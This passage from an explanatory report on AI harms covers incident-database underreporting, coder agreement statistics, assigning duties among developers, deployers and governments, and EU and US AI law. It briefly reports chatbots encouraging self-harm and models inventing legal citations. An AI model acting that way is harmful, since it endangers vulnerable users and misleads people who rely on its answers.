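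Uneven reporting also biases incident databases. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes of famous people, and too few problems that companies find during development and have no duty to publish. People who secretly use AI at work or in their studies have a reason not to report what goes wrong.

A type of harm with fewer recorded incidents can therefore have more real ones. The real reporting rates are unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that the databases record one malicious use in ten and only one in 10,000 cases in which AI's demand for power or water harms someone. The 198 malicious incidents would then represent about 2,000 real ones, and the three resource incidents would represent 30,000.

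A low count of incident reports is good evidence against a harm only if the harm would have produced many reports. If a popular chatbot told thousands of people a day to take a fatal dose of a common medicine, doctors and journalists would soon notice, so a lack of reports would be reassuring. But the 4.4 deaths a year that Qiang and colleagues attribute to the Southaven turbines could continue for decades without one report of a named victim. Someone classifying harms like these needs air measurements, health statistics or long studies.

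*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database totals as a minimum. A language model estimates lower and upper limits for the harm in each incident and adds them up for each of two periods. The method gives no answer if there is too little evidence. A rise in this minimum is still ambiguous, because journalists may have become more interested in the subject.

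### How often trained coders agree

Two people who read the same report may classify it differently. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This correction for chance matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents in 300 records. For one category, protections against conflicts of interest, they agreed on 291 records (97%), but in 290 of these they agreed that the label didn't apply. Chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, so kappa was only 0.17. Kappa was 0.91 for interventions by courts and police, which are easier to recognise.

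The best recent evidence on coding harms comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children. The results below show how closely two coders' labels for 150 of these incidents agreed before the coders discussed them. Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic similar to kappa.

| What the coders had to decide | Agreement |
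| --- | --- |
| Category of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| Main failure | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 0.58 (kappa) |

By convention, alpha should be above 0.80 for firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional. The coders disagreed most about boundaries such as the one between improper and malicious use, which depends on what the user intended.

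Part of the difficulty is that the coders had to choose a single main failure for each incident. For the death of a 14-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI companion for months, they chose the category of over-reliance or misleading humanlike design. They noted the lack of a response to signs of self-harm as a contributing failure, but it doesn't appear in the totals. Another careful coder could have chosen it as the main failure.

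People agree much less about likelihood and severity. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. They said how strongly they agreed that a harm was likely and that it was severe. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. Multiplying such ratings makes the disagreement larger. If one person rates a risk 3 on both scales and another rates it 4 on both, their scores are 9 and 16.

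The raters may have disagreed so much because "severe" had no fixed meaning. Examples for each rating, like the one about insulin, should help. Experience may also matter. In a small test for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people coded five AI security incidents and disagreed most about harm. The paper links this to two of them having much less background than the third. For *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues had volunteers make more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents over nine rounds, and revised the categories that people interpreted differently. An organisation can do the same with a few dozen of its own cases before it classifies the rest.

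### What the public overlooks

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a problem and recognising that AI contributed to it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues tested this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) with 960 people in the United States. Participants read scenarios illustrating 12 kinds of failure by a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso says that no African country's name starts with K. In another, Waso gives out a real person's address and phone number when someone asks for fun places to visit nearby.

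Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that reflected earlier choices about design and release, including how developers collect and use data. If people who report incidents are also unaware of these failures, databases will contain too few of them.

The survey left out the resources that AI consumes because they rarely show up in a single conversation. It therefore doesn't measure how well people understand environmental harm, which incident databases also cover badly.

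Even specialists found the scenarios hard to classify. After eight experts in responsible AI reviewed all 24, the researchers moved two to different categories and noted other plausible failures for four more. In one of those four, Waso cited nonexistent legal precedents in a letter contesting a parking ticket. The survey classed this as a lack of transparency about the model's limits, with hallucination as another possible failure. The 2025 study classed similar inventions in court cases as hallucination and improper use.

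### A checklist of common mistakes

- Classifying a topic, such as "privacy", instead of a specific harm to specific people.
- Blaming only the last person to act, without testing the model and the application.
- Recording a worst case as something that happened. Call the harm "potential" until there is evidence that somebody suffered it.
- Counting outputs, such as fake images, as victims.
- Counting news reports as incidents. One copy of the AI Incident Database held 6,787 reports of 1,405 incidents, almost five for each.
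- Leaving out the baseline, or changing it halfway through a comparison.
- Calling a harm immediate because the news of it was sudden.
- Rating severity only for a typical user.
- Filling every field. A guess looks the same as a finding once it is in a database, so the form needs an "unknown" option.

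## Deciding who should act, and what the law requires

When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, at least three parties could have prevented the error. The developer could have trained the model to answer "I don't know" rather than invent a case, the company that sold the research tool could have checked each citation against court records, and the lawyer could have looked the case up. Locating a risk narrows the choice of who should act, but it doesn't settle that choice or determine whom the law holds responsible.

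### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A common answer in law and economics is that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose a model invents telephone numbers, and 500 companies have built applications on it. Retraining the model would cost its developer $2 million. Adding a directory of checked numbers would cost each company $10,000, or $5 million in all. If both remedies work equally well, the developer should act. But if only 50 of the applications display telephone numbers, those 50 companies could solve the problem for $500,000, so they should act instead.

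The developer knows how often the model invents numbers, and each company knows whether its application displays them, so neither can do this sum alone. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose a rule that works better when information is divided. An organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain. This can give two organisations the same duty, which wastes some effort but leaves fewer gaps. The rule also covers organisations that could develop the capability, so a developer can't escape a duty by choosing not to test.

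The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply may also be its victim. If air filters for every home near the Memphis turbines cost less than pollution controls on the turbines, then under the principle the neighbours should buy filters. Most people would think that unfair. A court could order the company to pay for the filters, because the party that should act need not be the one that should pay.

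Who can most easily prevent a given kind of harm can also depend on who is using an AI tool. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but someone without a lawyer may not know that the tool can make up citations. The duty to check should fall on the lawyer when there is one, and otherwise on the maker of the tool.

### What each party can do

For emissions, "deployer" in this table includes whoever runs the data centre.

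| Harm | Developer | Deployer | User | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | Reward the model for admitting ignorance, and publish error rates | Connect the model to checked sources, and have someone review important answers | Check facts before relying on them | Set checking rules for courts and hospitals |
| Self-harm advice | Train and test the model on long conversations | Check ages, track warning signs across chats, offer human help | Very little in a crisis, though parents can turn on controls | Require crisis procedures, and give researchers access to data on outcomes |
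| Biased hiring | Test the model with matched applicants | Audit the whole screening process | Recruiters can review rejections, but applicants can do little | Enforce discrimination law, and compare rejections across employers |
| Sexual deepfakes | Remove sexual images from training data, and train the model to refuse | Filter images and remove them quickly | Don't make or share them | Ban the tools, and prosecute people who make the images |
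| Emissions | Build efficient models, and publish the energy used in training | Choose smaller models and cleaner power | Avoid needless video and agent tasks | Require permits, exhaust monitors and public reporting |

A user can easily prevent a sexual deepfake by not making one, but the people who make them are the least likely to refrain voluntarily. That is a reason both to punish them and to put duties on developers and deployers. In hiring, each employer sees only its own applicants, so only the government can easily see whether many employers are rejecting the same people.

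### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. Lawmakers added the model rules late in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

On the model track, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open models are exempt from the documentation duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

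"Systemic risk" here has the Act's narrow meaning, a risk of large-scale harm (for example, to public health or fundamental rights) that is specific to models' high-impact capabilities. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how developers can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over any they find.

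On the use track, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for one of eight areas, including hiring, education and the courts. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called its provider, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring system must follow its instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants about it.

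The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and progress in setting up national authorities was slow. The table lists the new dates along with those the law left unchanged.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
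| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those developers, and duties to tell people when they are talking to an AI or looking at a deepfake |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes, and machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
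| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk dates match those in *Artificial Intelligence*, a June press release from the Council of the EU. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes.

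The hiring rules are weaker than their dates alone suggest. If a company starts selling a screening tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to the tool unless the company later significantly changes its design. A private employer could keep using it for years. Discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected applicant would have less documentation to rely on.

The amendments also affect who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a companion app that a small firm builds on someone else's model. If an authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the Office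 to assess the matter, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### How the deepfake ban divides responsibility

The new ban on sexual deepfakes is the clearest example of a law that gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider breaks it by offering a system whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their explicit consent. A provider also breaks it by offering a system without adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without much technical work. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images.

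The European Union's recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering images and acting on complaints. The first two change the model and the others change the application. A provider can choose whichever work best, as long as the result is reliable, and this flexibility suits a harm that lies in both the model and the application.

The ban covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. Many of the pictures Grok made put women in bikinis, and the ban probably wouldn't cover some of those, although other laws may apply. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate at home would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law.

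### Harms that fall between the tracks

Self-harm advice from a general chatbot fits neither track well. Companionship isn't one of the eight high-risk areas, and self-harm isn't one of the four risks in the code. A developer could still identify it as another systemic risk, perhaps to public health. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. But a regulator would have to prove the distortion, which is harder than checking whether a company has a crisis procedure.

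A talking teddy bear is harder to classify. Under the amended Act, AI that only assists users or adds convenience isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A toy that teaches a four-year-old to light matches arguably falls into the second group. Even then, the high-risk rules would apply only if toy safety law required an outside assessment of the toy, and they don't start until August 2028.

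The high-risk rules don't cover most ordinary confabulation either. Cooking isn't a high-risk use, for example, even though an invented food-safety fact in a recipe app can make someone ill. The cook may still have some protection under consumer law.

The Act's rules for models address emissions only by requiring developers to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. The Act doesn't limit that consumption, and an energy figure for a model wouldn't show where the exhaust goes. The permit dispute near Memphis is about air pollution law, which applies to a turbine regardless of what it powers and fits this harm better.

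The tracks also miss harms that arise only when many systems act together. Ten employers could each pass an audit while their hiring tools all rejected the same applicant. Goemans and colleagues call such combined results "diffusion effects" and say that tests of a model can't predict them. A regulator could look for these effects by asking employers for anonymised decisions on the same test applications.

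### Laws and bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York City also has a law on hiring tools.

The table marks whether each measure is aimed at models, uses or companies. A rule is aimed at companies if its duties depend on a firm's size or cover how the firm is run.

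| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Aimed at | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Law | Models and companies | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California SB 243 | Law | Use | Crisis procedures and protections for minors in companion chatbots |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law | Use | Bias audits of hiring tools and notice to candidates |
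| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Models and companies | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models and companies | Government testing, safety standards and liability |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Proposal | Use | Safer design and parental settings for children's use of chatbots |

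California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As in OpenAI's governance framework, deaths spread over many separate conversations would not count. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state.

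SB 243 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours and remind the user that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. The law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, so it probably includes some general chatbots not marketed as companions. But a company has fewer duties when it doesn't know a user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out.

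*Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, announced the SAFE KIDS Act in June as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. The act is separate from the similarly named SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office.

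*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would have independent organisations test the models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff.

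The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A user whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm may not count as a third party, so this liability might not help the families who are suing OpenAI. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

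The White House is acting ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Why the label affects which government can act

In the United States, a state's power to pass an AI law could depend on whether the law regulates a model or its use. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A later draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, for three years, only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

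The first version of the FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Like California's law, it started from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, explains that this count included later substantial changes to a model and the higher tiers depended on what a company spent on AI development. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the "large" tier at $1 billion of spending over three years plus $50 million in revenue. Under that version, states could still have regulated deployment.

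A state could therefore have required a companion chatbot to show a crisis line, but it might have had trouble requiring the developer to train the model differently. Many rules would have been hard to classify as governing either the product or the training. For example, if a state had required a chatbot to stay safe after 200 messages, the company might have had to retrain the model. The distinction matters less for now because none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

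### Whether to regulate models or uses

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue for governing AI by its use. They point out that a model that occasionally writes false summaries poses little risk when summarising a film review but a lot when summarising a contract. A rule strict enough for contracts would burden people summarising film reviews for no benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing emails supports the same conclusion, because the model lacks the information that makes the email malicious.

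California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), that bill would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out large models but mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

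The best reply is that a rule about uses works only if users obey it. An employer can be required to audit its hiring tool, but someone who wants to make a pathogen won't comply with such a rule. If a model can be downloaded, a regulator's last chance to intervene may be before the developer releases it. Some harms could also occur before a product exists, for example if a company's staff use a dangerous model for research, so the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use.

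Supporters of rules on models can also cite Piorkowski and colleagues, who say that a risk such as hallucination stays with a model when the model's use changes. They want companies to assess it once and reuse the results. If 500 companies need the same assessment, it makes sense for the developer to do it for all of them.

Rules for models also have a practical advantage, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and a regulator can watch a few companies closely. But this advantage may shrink. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. If that held for a dangerous task, a model trained with 10²³ operations could perform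 it as well as one at California's threshold of 10²⁶, and the frontier rules would not apply to the smaller model.

Goemans and colleagues want to supplement rules for models with rules for systems, the companies that provide them, AI agents and the cloud services that run them. Rules for companies can cover security and internal research, which no test of a single model can assess. They are less useful against a three-person firm that sells a "nudification" app, because thresholds based on spending would exclude it.

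Choosing between rules for models and rules for their use is easier for particular harms than for AI in general. Biological weapons need model rules, because the harm could be enormous and the person causing it won't cooperate. Hiring mainly needs use rules, because the same model can produce different gaps between groups when given different instructions. Self-harm advice needs both, because a deployer can't retrain a model that encourages dangerous ideas, and a developer may not know that another company has put its model in an app for lonely teenagers.

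### What developers have to tell deployers

Neither approach works if deployers don't know what they are buying. Piorkowski and colleagues say that companies that acquire a model often don't get details of how the developer built it and tested it for risks. Public model cards are a poor substitute, since most of the ones Rao and colleagues collected had no section on risks.

From December 2027, EU law will require suppliers to share more. A company that supplies a general-purpose model for a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the system's provider about information, technical access and other help. Under a separate rule, a company whose finished system someone else turns into a high-risk one must hand over documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change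 its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement could discourage careless use, but a company that ignores it would have to make its product safe with less information.

Whatever the law requires, a deployer needs at least the following from a developer:

- The model's version, and notice before it changes. A chatbot that passed its tests on Monday may behave differently after an update on Friday.
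- Known failures, with the rate for each and what the rate is a percentage of.
- The conditions of the tests, including languages, tools, types of user and length of conversation.
- Which safeguards are in the model and which exist only in the developer's own app. A company that uses the developer interface may have to build the missing ones itself.
- Uses that the developer advises against, with reasons.
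- Energy use per request for typical and demanding tasks.
- A way to test the model privately and report problems.

Developers shouldn't publish everything, and Barrett and colleagues accept that they can leave details such as security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

Documents also can't replace a deployer's own tests, because a model that does well in a recipe app may do badly in a crisis chat. Gardhouse and colleagues add that disclosure doesn't solve the problem of "many hands" in AI agents, where one company trains the model, another builds the agent and others supply its tools. Each company could describe its own part accurately and still not know how the parts behave together.

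The developer also needs information from the companies that use its model. If three companies that run companion apps each learn that one user received a dangerous reply, each may treat it as an isolated failure. A developer that hears about all three can check whether they have a common cause, and then warn the other companies that use the model.
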